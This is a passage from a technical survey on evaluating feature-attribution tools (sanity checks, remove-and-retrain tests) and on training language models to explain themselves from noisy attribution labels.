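A trained and a random network may also respond to the same part of the input. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A correct tool should highlight the digit for a trained network, and it may also be correct to highlight it for a random one, since random networks react to shapes too. In that case, similar outputs are not evidence against the tool.

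Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where a trained network and a random one should respond to different things. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to distinguish whole digits from halves. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the correct answer. On these tasks, guided backpropagation produced visibly different pictures for trained and random networks, and for the espresso and the baboon it highlighted the photograph that determined the answer. They conclude that the check is no reason to prefer plain gradients to guided backpropagation, and that it may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between tools.

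Their evidence consists of example pictures rather than measured similarities, but the argument still holds. However, it is a stronger defense of the tool than of the labels. If a tool gives the same output for trained and random networks on the task that supplies the training data, those labels carry little information about the weights, even if the tool would pass the randomization test on another task.

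In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to the order of randomization. The test starts at the output and works down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of it. If those layers ignore the surface of a lake in a photograph, randomizing the layers above them can't make the network respond to it, and a correct tool should give the lake a low score both before and after. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. By a theorem in the paper, if one of two equally large groups of signals is at least ten times as strong as the other, the chance that a random layer lets the weaker group make the larger positive contribution is at most about 3 percent.

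Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of such a network, the network's outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too. The choice of layer can matter a lot. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports rank correlations of about 0.1 when any one of three layers was randomized, but 0.92 when a fourth was randomized instead. A tool's output should still change when every layer is randomized, but Adebayo and colleagues reported that the output of guided backpropagation stayed the same.

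### Passing because of noise

Binder and colleagues also show that a tool can do well on the check by being noisy. For two patches of scores $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor nearly zero, and that counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so they may owe part of their good results to this.

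A different kind of test supports the suspicion. Binder and colleagues blurred the image regions that each tool scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence in its answer fell. It fell further with guided backpropagation than with plain gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients, although guided backpropagation does worse than all three on the randomization check. This test is also flawed, because blurred patches make unusual images. Binder and colleagues do not dispute that explanations should depend on the weights, but they recommend using the randomization check only to see whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the tools that pass.

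In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the check in two ways. The first averages a tool's output over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing trained and random networks. Gradient tools then looked less sensitive, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but the largest gap between tools narrowed only from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

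The second repair drops the comparison of individual scores. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the tool's output becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}.$$

Here $e$ and $\hat e$ are the scores for the trained and the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of their histogram, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many values. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the original result. Scores drawn at random, which should rank last, sometimes ranked above real tools. Hedström and colleagues found that the output of every tool they tested changed at least somewhat, so all of them pass if the test is only whether the output changes.

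The second repair helps little with top-word labels, because a histogram does not record which word has which score. A tool's top word could change in every text after randomization, and $q$ could still be 0.

Passing any version of the check does not prove that a tool is correct. For example, a program could use the model's weights to seed a random number generator and give each word a random score. Its output would change completely with the weights, so it would pass, but the scores would not explain the model's behavior. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

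### Erasure, LIME and Integrated Gradients

The training work described so far takes its labels mainly from erasure, LIME and Integrated Gradients, and none of it uses guided backpropagation. Integrated Gradients is the only one of those three methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, repeated the test of Integrated Gradients on text. They fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews and randomized it from the output layer down, ten times for each layer. The median cosine similarity between the original and new scores was close to zero from the first randomized layer on. The scores also looked quite different for a model trained on shuffled labels. On photographs, the same tool's output stayed recognizable because it multiplies each gradient by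 the input. On text, the tool scores each of the many numbers that represent a word, then adds up these scores. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think the effect of the multiplication largely cancels out in the sum.

So Integrated Gradients passes the test on this text model, but the evidence covers only about ten sentences. The rank correlations also varied more between trials than they did for photographs, and a median near zero can hide individual trials where the scores stayed similar or reversed. Adding up the numbers for each word, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, may also make a tool more sensitive to the weights but worse at explaining the model. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested gradient times input, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, on BERT. When they averaged over the numbers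 that represent a word, which ranks words exactly as adding does, the tool scored 0.36 out of 1 over five desirable properties on one task. When they used the overall size of those numbers, ignoring their signs, it scored 0.80.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested erasure in *Double Trouble* by randomizing only the last layer of BERT classifiers. On film reviews, 71 percent of words changed from counting for the answer to counting against it, or the reverse. This shows that the scores depend on the weights, as expected of a tool that computes them from the model's outputs, but not that top-word labels would change. In a classifier with two classes, a new last layer may simply swap "positive" and "negative". Every score for "positive" then changes sign, but the model's answer also flips, so the word that best supports the new answer is the same as before. If the signs were independent and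 random, only about half would change, so the 71 percent may partly reflect such swaps.

Pham and colleagues also tested a variant of erasure that replaces a word with BERT's guesses instead of deleting it. This was meant to avoid unnatural texts, but it makes the scores depend on how well BERT can predict the missing word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997 when that word is missing. The tool therefore puts "hot" back almost every time, and the average probability of the classifier's answer can fall by at most 0.0003, even if the answer depends entirely on that word. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomizations. BERT's top guess was the missing word 49 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the dataset, so this affects many words. A model trained on labels from this variant could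 learn to give predictable words low scores, using its knowledge of English and without learning anything about the classifier.

The evidence on LIME is less direct. Atanasova and colleagues compared pairs of text networks, some trained and some with random weights, to test whether LIME's scores differed more when the networks' internal activity differed more. LIME often did well on this test, especially with BERT, although no tool was best in every case. This is evidence that LIME responds to the model, but it does not show how often LIME's top word would stay the same after randomization.

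All of these text models are classifiers, and a pass on BERT may not carry over to models that generate text, such as the Tulu 2 and Llama 3.1 models that Doi, Admoni and their colleagues trained. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied four tools to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They rated by eye how much the outputs changed when the weights were random, giving larger changes higher ratings. Guided backpropagation scored 7 on one network, 5 on another and 1 on the third. The first network lacks the type of unit at which guided backpropagation discards negative values, so on that network the tool is equivalent to a plain gradient. Integrated Gradients scored 7 on the first network and 5 on the other two. Because results can vary by network, anyone who trains a model on a tool's labels would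 need to run the check on that model, with the same tool settings and the same texts.

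## What does removing features and retraining show about the tools?

A tool's scores can depend on the model's weights and still rank the wrong features highest. Researchers usually check the ranking with a deletion test, in which they remove the highest-scoring features a few at a time and record how quickly the model's confidence in its answer falls. An insertion test instead adds the highest-scoring features to an empty or blurred input. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognizes an albatross in a photograph. Removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients produced a deletion score of 0.27 (lower is better), which means that roughly 27 percent of the pixels had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing the bird.

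### Why a loss of confidence is hard to interpret

Researchers have to replace each removed feature with something, and the result depends on the replacement. Hama and colleagues explain that a network may classify an oval of real pixels on a grey background as a balloon, while blurring may hide very little from a network that can still classify blurred pictures well. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that, for images, the replacements that remove the most information also produce the images least like those used in training. When confidence falls, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or the input may just be unlike the training images.

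Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Their image classifier correctly labelled about 76.7 percent of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection. When they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.5 percent, so most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it.

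Another test used an artificial dataset with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the answer. The worst possible ranking puts the twelve useless features first. Without retraining, removing features in that order reduced accuracy early on, so the ranking looked reasonably good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until all twelve useless features were gone.

### Remove and retrain

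Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which has four steps:

1. Use the tool to score every pixel of every image in the training and test data.
2. Replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels, from 10 to 90 percent, with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times.
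4. Do the same with randomly chosen pixels and compare the results.

If a tool finds the pixels that matter, removing them and retraining the model should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, photographs of bird species (Birdsnap) and photographs of food (Food 101). With 90 percent of pixels removed, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random selection on all three datasets, and even worse than an edge detector. Without retraining, all three tools had seemed to work, because removing their top-ranked pixels quickly reduced accuracy.

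SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. Both also use noisy copies of the image, but SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging, and VarGrad measures how much the gradients vary between copies. On ImageNet, removing the 90 percent of pixels that either method ranked highest reduced the retrained network's accuracy to 10 to 11 percent.

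In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues reported the opposite test, which keeps the highest-scoring pixels and replaces the rest, so a good tool should leave accuracy high. They called it a poor way to tell tools apart because the tools' results were close. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for two tools under both tests.

| Dataset and test | Random | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad-Squared |
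|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top 90% removed (lower is better) | 63.5 | 68.2 | 11.1 |
| ImageNet, top 10% kept (higher is better) | 63.6 | 70.4 | 63.3 |
| Birdsnap, top 90% removed (lower is better) | 38.1 | 60.3 | 12.4 |
| Birdsnap, top 10% kept (higher is better) | 37.2 | 62.6 | 55.3 |
| Food 101, top 90% removed (lower is better) | 68.4 | 80.9 | 8.3 |
| Food 101, top 10% kept (higher is better) | 68.1 | 82.4 | 73.1 |

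On every dataset, Integrated Gradients does worse than random when its top-ranked pixels are removed, but better than random when only those pixels are kept. SmoothGrad-Squared does much better than Integrated Gradients in the first test and worse in the second.

### What negative scores do to the ranking

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for this reversal. Integrated Gradients gives positive scores to pixels that support the answer, negative scores to pixels that count against it, and scores near zero to pixels that hardly matter. Removing the top 90 percent therefore leaves the most negative pixels, which can be very informative. In one of the paper's pictures, the pixels left from a handwritten 7 form a 1, and a new network trained on such images could learn to label that pattern a 7. SmoothGrad-Squared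 gives no negative scores, so its lowest-scoring pixels are the ones the network barely responds to. Hooker and colleagues had already found that ignoring the signs of the scores lifted the simple tools slightly above random.

On handwritten digits, Cai and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients ranked last of three tools under ROAR but first when they kept the top pixels instead of removing them. They recommend keeping pixels, and adjusting only the last layer of the original network instead of training a new one. Adjusting only the last layer is about 100 times faster and stays closer to the model that the tool explained. They also argue for their approach on the grounds that Integrated Gradients then ranks first, as its theory predicts. That argument is partly circular, because the test is meant to check whether the theory holds in practice. On a larger image transformer, Integrated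 Gradients did about as badly as a random baseline, even in the tests they recommend.

For top-word labels, a test that keeps features is the more relevant of the two. These labels use only the highest positive score, so they are the same whether the lowest-scoring words are uninformative or count strongly against the answer.

### A new network is a different model

Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for the strangeness of altered inputs. It does this by measuring accuracy on a different network from the one the tool explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this difference, but argued that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not fall, either the features were useless or other features carried the same information.

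This reasoning works less well for a model that relies on unusual cues. Suppose a model classifies posts about concerts as positive because of the word "concert", even when the rest of the post is negative. A tool that correctly names "concert" would score poorly under ROAR, because a new model trained without that word could use the rest of the post and lose little accuracy. A fixed list of emotional words would score well, because removing those words from every post removes most of the sentiment. But the list would be the same for every model, and a self-explanation is supposed to reveal what a particular model did.

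Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove that a ranking with no information about the model can beat one that has it. Let $A$ be a tool's scores for an input $X$, and let $\tilde A$ be the same scores after some processing that does not consult the model, such as blurring. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the tool. The data processing inequality then gives

$$I(Z;\tilde A \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X),$$

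where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing the scores in this way can never add information about the model, but it can improve the ROAR result.

The proof uses inputs made of two random bits, where the correct label is always the first bit. Suppose a model relies on the first bit for a random half of the inputs and on the second bit for the rest, and the tool reports this correctly. Removing the bit that the tool names leaves the first bit in place half the time, so a new model can reach 75 percent accuracy. If the tool's scores are replaced with a fixed rule that always names the first bit, the new model can only guess, and its accuracy falls to 50 percent. ROAR therefore gives the fixed rule the better result, although the rule contains no information about the model.

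Song and colleagues then looked for the same effect in practice by blurring the scores of several tools on three image datasets. One kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. This is probably because neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network loses less when the removed pixels are scattered than when they form one large hole. On bird photographs, removing a random 50 percent of the pixels left an accuracy of 71 percent, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left 28 percent, even though neither choice of pixels depends on the model. The effect of removing connected regions may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

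All of these experiments used images, and blurring has no obvious equivalent for a list of words. The two-bit example does apply to text, because a fixed rule for naming words can also remove the most useful information without depending on the model.

### Retraining on text

Redundant words can distort the results of ROAR as well as erasure. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A tool may correctly mark "great" as important, but a new model trained without that word can use "liked" and lose no accuracy. The paper's solution, Recursive ROAR, masks the 10 percent of words the tool ranks highest, trains a new model, runs the tool again on that model, and masks the next 10 percent. After "great" is masked, a good tool should mark "liked" as important.

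They summarize each tool's result in one number. Let $p(r)$ be the accuracy after masking the share $r$ of words that the tool ranks highest, and $b(r)$ the accuracy after masking the same share at random. The score is in essence

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r)-b(1)\big)\,dr}.$$

A tool that does no better than random scores 0 percent, and a tool would score 100 percent if masking the few words it ranks highest did as much damage as masking all of them. Madsen and colleagues tested up to four tools on eight datasets, using an LSTM and the transformer RoBERTa. The table gives some of their scores.

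| Task | Gradients, LSTM | Integrated Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Diabetes in medical records | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Questions that need three facts from a story | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No tool was best throughout. On sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients was worse than random for the LSTM but the best of the three tools tested on RoBERTa. The value of −27.9 is very uncertain, but most of the other differences in the table are too large to be noise. Accuracy usually fell most when the first 10 or 20 percent of words were masked, which is encouraging for top-word labels because it suggests that the tools rank the most important words better than the rest.

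Recursive ROAR still does not test one particular model, because the tool explains a newly trained model in every round after the first. Madsen and colleagues say that their results apply to an architecture. They also warn that the masks can reveal the correct label. Suppose "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, and the tool marks it as important only there. Masking then removes "and" from positive reviews but leaves it in negative ones, so a new model can recognize a negative review by its "and". This makes the tool look worse than it is.

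The computation required is another obstacle. Madsen and colleagues consider retraining infeasible with SHAP, which takes too long to run on a whole dataset, and difficult with large language models. Neither they nor Hooker and colleagues tested erasure or LIME, which supply most of the labels used to train self-explanations.

### Getting the model used to missing words

An approach that needs less compute is to train a model once on inputs with random parts missing, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar to it. In *F-Fidelity* (2024), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the model this way and test every tool on it. They never remove a larger share of an input than was removed in training. Because the random gaps do not depend on any tool, the copy cannot learn to infer the answer from the pattern of gaps.

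The F-Fidelity paper checked its test by adding increasing amounts of noise to one tool's scores, which produced six versions whose correct order was known. In one experiment, the tool was Grad-CAM and the data was a set of small photographs. When the top pixels were removed, F-Fidelity scored −0.60, ordinary deletion 0.81 and ROAR 0.99, on a scale where −1 means the correct order and 1 its exact reverse. ROAR had put the noisiest versions first. When the top pixels were kept instead, all three tests recovered the correct order. Ordinary deletion also ordered the six versions correctly on short film reviews, so the strange inputs that deletion creates may do less harm there. But ranking noisy copies of one explanation is easier than ranking tools that make different kinds of error.

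F-Fidelity still measures a fine-tuned copy of the model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by including masked texts in the model's ordinary fine-tuning, so that researchers can explain, test and use the same model. The method is for masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, and it has to be part of training from the start.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) leave the model unchanged and vary how they remove words. They keep the 20 percent of words that a tool scores highest and either delete the others or replace them with words from other texts. They compare the result with those from 50 random selections of the same size. A tool's win rate is the share of random selections it beats, so 50 percent is no better than chance.

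The tests covered seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, scores based on the model's attention weights won 86 percent of the time when the other words were deleted, but 43 percent when they were replaced. Scores based on gradients won about 83 to 84 percent of the time either way, so which of the two tools ranks first depends on the removal method. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and tool, deletion gave a win rate below 50 percent. Most of these involved gradients, which often gave their highest scores to words like "a" at the start of the sentence.

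Basu and Chakraborty also tested LIME on BERT, measuring how much of the original prediction remained when they kept only the top words. On short film-review sentences, LIME did best of four tools, scoring 0.62 against 0.39 for gradients. On full-length reviews, gradients did best with 0.52, while LIME scored 0.18. LIME's good result on short texts therefore gives little reason to trust its labels for long ones.

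### Choosing a test for the labels

A tool can also do well at measuring overall importance but badly at picking the top word. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) introduces a tool that did better on measures of how it spreads importance over the text than on insertion tests. The paper explains that the tool gives many words similar scores, so a little noise can change their order. This would be a serious weakness for top-word labels.

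A claim that a faithfulness metric validated a tool is incomplete unless it names the metric, the method of removing words, the model and the task. Testing erasure labels with the masking operation that produced them, as Doi and colleagues did, favours those labels because the same measurement was used to choose them. A more informative test would use the model that supplied the labels, replace the labelled word with words from other texts, and compare the effect with that of replacing a random word.

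## What should a model learn from labels that are partly wrong?

Even a well-tested tool will produce some wrong labels. A model trained on them does not have to repeat the mistakes, because errors in different directions can cancel out over many examples. In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens. They trained networks to predict attribution scores directly, to avoid running a slow tool on every input, and they used inexact labels because exact ones took too long to compute. They did not train language models to explain themselves, but their theory applies to any model that learns scores from inexact labels by minimizing squared error.

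### Noise slows training, but bias stays

Let $\phi(x)$ be the true scores for an input $x$, $\tilde\phi(x)$ the label that a tool produces in one run, and $\phi_\theta(x)$ the trained model's prediction. Many tools sample at random, so their labels for the same input vary from run to run around an average, $\mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi(x)\mid x]$. Covert and colleagues define

$$B = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi(x)\mid x]\big\|^2, \qquad N = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\tilde\phi(x) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi(x)\mid x]\big\|^2.$$

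The label bias $B$ is the squared distance between the tool's average label and the true score. The label noise $N$ measures how widely individual labels scatter around that average.

Training minimizes the error on the labels, $\tilde L = \mathbb{E}\|\phi_\theta(x) - \tilde\phi(x)\|^2$, but users care about the error on the true scores, $L = \mathbb{E}\|\phi_\theta(x) - \phi(x)\|^2$. To connect the two, Covert and colleagues split the error on the labels into two parts:

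$$\tilde L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\phi_\theta(x) - \mathbb{E}[\tilde\phi(x)\mid x]\big\|^2 + N.$$

Nothing the model does can change $N$, so training can only reduce the other part, which pulls each prediction towards the tool's average label. The typical distance from the prediction to that average is $\sqrt{\tilde L - N}$, and the distance from the average to the truth is $\sqrt B$. The distance from the prediction to the truth therefore lies between the difference and the sum of these two:

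$$\Big(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} - \sqrt{B}\Big)^2 \le L \le \Big(\sqrt{\tilde L - N} + \sqrt{B}\Big)^2.$$

If the labels are unbiased, $B = 0$ and both sides equal $\tilde L - N$. A model that fits the labels as well as possible then learns the true scores. If the labels are biased, the best possible fit still leaves an error of exactly $B$, which more data does not reduce.

Noise affects how long training takes. Covert and colleagues prove this for a linear model that learns by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each example. After $T$ steps, the average gap between the error on the labels and its minimum is at most

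$$\frac{c\,(N_q + k)}{T+1},$$

where $N_q$ is a version of $N$ that gives more weight to large inputs, and $c$ and $k$ depend on the inputs and on the size of the weights the model has to learn. More noise means more steps, and very high noise can make training fail in practice. Covert and colleagues expect neural networks to behave in a similar way, but the proof does not cover them.

Suppose the true score of a word is 0.30, and a tool gives unbiased labels with a standard deviation of 0.20. Labels of 0.10 and 0.50 are then common, and a single label has an expected squared error of 0.04. The average of $n$ independent labels has an expected squared error of $0.04/n$, or 0.0004 for a hundred labels, so a model that learns this average learns a score close to 0.30.

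Another tool has no noise but always adds 0.10. Its labels are all 0.40, and their squared error of 0.01 is a quarter of the noisy tool's average. But a model trained on them learns 0.40, and more labels don't reduce its error. With five or more labels, a model trained on the noisy tool's labels is more accurate on average.

The lower half of the bound allows a model to be more accurate than its labels. If the true value is 0.30 and the labels are 0.40, a model that predicts 0.35 has a squared error of 0.0025, while one that predicts 0.45 has a squared error of 0.0225. Theories of strong models that learn from weaker ones build on the favourable case. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) argues that a student corrects its teacher's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional errors. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong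 Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) takes a result that relates the student's gain to how far it fails to fit the teacher, and extends it to the loss function used to train classifiers. A model trained on attribution labels would improve on them in this way only if the tool's mistakes were harder to learn than the truth.

### Accurate labels that taught the wrong scores

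Covert and colleagues tested the theory on a transformer that sorts photographs into ten classes. They divided each photograph into 196 patches and trained a second network to predict every patch's Shapley value. They started this network from the classifier's weights, added a few layers, and trained it on about 9,500 images with one inexact label each. They also computed nearly exact values for 100 images as ground truth, using a million subsets of patches per image.

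The labels came from three methods of estimating Shapley values. Permutation sampling adds patches in random orders and averages how much each one changes the classifier's output, which gives an unbiased estimate. KernelSHAP fits a weighted sum to the classifier's outputs on random subsets of patches, and its small bias shrinks as the number of subsets grows. SGD-Shapley fits the same weighted sum in many small steps, and earlier work had shown it to be considerably biased.

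A network trained on KernelSHAP labels from only 512 subsets was about as accurate as KernelSHAP itself with 20,000 subsets, roughly 40 times as many. Permutation sampling gave similar results, and the networks also did well on new images. With SGD-Shapley, the trained network was worse than its own labels on all four measures (squared error, two kinds of correlation, and the share of scores with the correct sign). Yet SGD-Shapley's labels often had the lowest squared error of the three tools, so a researcher who chose a tool by that measure could have picked the worst one for training.

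The results for LIME were less clear. Its scores were close to zero for most images and large for a few, and those few dominated the squared error. The trained network had a lower squared error than its labels but ranked the patches less accurately. When Covert and colleagues rescaled every label to the same overall size, the network ranked patches somewhat better than its labels, at least when the labels were noisy. Rescaling noisy labels biases them slightly, so a network can sometimes improve on labels that are slightly biased. The poorer ranking without rescaling matters for training on top-word labels, which depend only on the ranking.

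### When a tool gives the same label every time

Erasure involves no sampling, so running it twice on the same model and text gives the same scores. By Covert and colleagues' definition, its noise is zero and all of its error is bias. But a model sees most training texts only a few times and has to generalize from one text to others, so an error that follows no pattern across texts is hard to learn and in practice acts like noise.

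An experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) supports this. The researchers trained simple student classifiers on the internal representations of a model from the GPT-4 family, using two sets of equally accurate labels. In one set, they flipped correct labels at random, and the students became much more accurate than their labels. The other set came from weaker classifiers that used only some of the features available to the students, so the students could reproduce their mistakes exactly. These students barely improved on their labels.

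In a more extreme test, the researchers added the weak label to the prompt itself, so the model could simply copy it. Language models trained this way closed about 0.2 percent of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and that of a strong model trained on correct labels. Without the label in the prompt, they closed about 20 percent. The outcome depends on how easily a model can predict the errors, and a tool's bias toward full stops or the first word is easy to predict.

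### Labels that consist of one word

Covert and colleagues' bound is about scores, whereas Doi and colleagues train on single words. The loss is then cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Let $q(w)$ be the share of labels that name the word $w$, among texts that the model cannot tell apart in any useful way, and let $p(w)$ be the model's probability for that word. The average loss is

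$$-\sum_w q(w)\log p(w),$$

which is smallest when $p(w) = q(w)$ for every word. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Trained Model in Supervised Deep Learning is a Conditional Risk Minimizer*, prove the corresponding result for image classifiers: the ideal model's output probabilities are exactly the proportions of the labels, including the wrong ones.

If the model gives its most likely word as the explanation, the explanation is correct whenever the right word is the most common label. The table shows three invented sets of labels for nine-word texts.

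| Errors in the labels | Right word | One particular wrong word | Each of the other seven | Most likely output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% wrong, at random | 60% | 5% | 5% | right |
| 72% wrong, at random | 28% | 9% | 9% | right |
| 60% wrong, always the same kind of word | 40% | 60% | 0% | wrong |

If an attribution tool names the right word 60 percent of the time and otherwise errs at random, a model trained on its labels learns to give the right word as its most likely answer. The model will still name a wrong word 40 percent of the time if it samples words according to their probabilities. Random errors can outnumber correct labels without changing the most likely answer. But if the tool names the same kind of wrong word 60 percent of the time, such as the determiner before the decisive noun, the model learns to name that kind of word.

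This extension to one-word explanations is inferred from the theory, not from an experiment with attribution labels. Experiments on classifiers fit it fairly well. Xie and colleagues changed labels on pictures of handwritten digits. Accuracy hardly suffered when they spread the errors evenly over the other digits, but when every wrong label was the next digit up, it dropped sharply once only half the labels were correct. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that networks learned the digits from twenty randomly assigned labels for every correct one. This held even when some wrong digits were more common than others, as long as the correct digit remained the most common by a small margin.

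Systematic errors can harm a model even when most labels are correct. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a small text classifier that reached about 87 percent accuracy with clean labels. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they replaced 20 percent of the labels with random wrong ones, and by 7.4 points when they replaced the same share with the option most easily confused with the correct one. They ran each condition only once, and they used the test items to help choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference. Random errors can also harm language models. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a model's explanations stopped matching its behaviour when only 60 percent of the labels were correct.

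### Labels that are true but answer a narrower question

Covert and colleagues could measure bias because a Shapley value has an exact definition. Their experiments show that a network can learn to predict what a tool would output if the tool were given far more computation, but not that this output is the right explanation. There is no agreed formula for the true label when a model has to identify which word was the reason for its answer, so whether a label is biased depends on which question it is meant to answer.

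An erasure label is a true fact about how the model's output changes when a word is blacked out, and anyone can confirm it by running the model. The label becomes misleading when people read it as the reason for the model's answer. In "What an awful, terrible morning", where either adjective is enough for the model to answer "negative", blacking out "morning" lowers the probability of that answer more than blacking out any other single word, but the model didn't choose "negative" because of "morning" in any ordinary sense.

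The same labels can therefore have no bias or a large one, depending on what they are meant to measure. Erasure gives each adjective a score of 0, while its Shapley value is 0.225. If the labels are meant to measure each word's average contribution as words are revealed in different orders, the erasure labels for this text have a squared error of $2 \times 0.225^2$, or about 0.10. If they are meant to measure the effect of blacking out one word, the erasure labels are exact and the Shapley values have that same squared error.

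A model that learned to imitate erasure perfectly could predict how blacking out any one word would change the probability of its answer. These predictions would describe its own behaviour, and a model that relied on other words would have to learn different labels. But an explanation that calls "hate" the most important word is misleading, and neither more data nor a more precise run of the tool would fix that wording. Researchers could instead train the model to reply that blacking out "hate" would lower its confidence the most.

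People make the same mistake with tools other than erasure. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a medical study that used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria for clinical trials mattered. The medical researchers took values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the measured benefit to patients. That does not follow, even if the values are computed correctly.

For models that generate text, the question must also specify whether the model's own earlier words may receive credit. When *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* allowed this on 120 factual questions, those words received 29 percent of the credit and the user's question received 25 percent. If a label is only "the most important word was X", the model cannot learn from it whether its own words were eligible.

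### Labels with systematic errors

Other labels are wrong answers to the question researchers meant to ask. Examples include labels from SGD-Shapley and from the variant of erasure in which BERT often puts the missing word back. A model that imitated these labels perfectly would learn the true score plus the error.

A model trained on partly wrong labels could still learn something about itself, because the labels depend partly on its weights. For one-word explanations, a low bias $B$ doesn't guarantee good labels, because the harm depends on which words the error affects. Suppose a tool adds 0.10 to the score of every word in a ten-word text. Then $B$ is $10 \times 0.10^2 = 0.10$, but the order of the words stays the same and the top word is still correct. If the tool adds 0.10 only to the first word, $B$ is just 0.01. But if that word's true score is 0.22, its new score of 0.32 is higher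 than the decisive word's 0.30, and the label is wrong.

A label counts as true but narrow only if it answers a question someone might ask about the model without thinking of the tool, such as "Would the answer change if this word were blacked out?" When BERT fills in the missing word instead, how much the answer changes depends partly on what BERT guesses.

Models seem to pick up systematic errors from their labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) studies a model that finds names in text after training on labels written by a language model. About 80 percent of the names it missed or only partly marked were in places where the language model had also made a mistake, as were 55 percent of the names it put in the wrong category. Some of this overlap probably comes from passages that are hard for any model, so the labels may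 not have caused all of these errors.

### Labels that hardly depend on the model

A perfect imitator of a tool that ignores the model's weights learns nothing about itself, even if the labels happen to be accurate.

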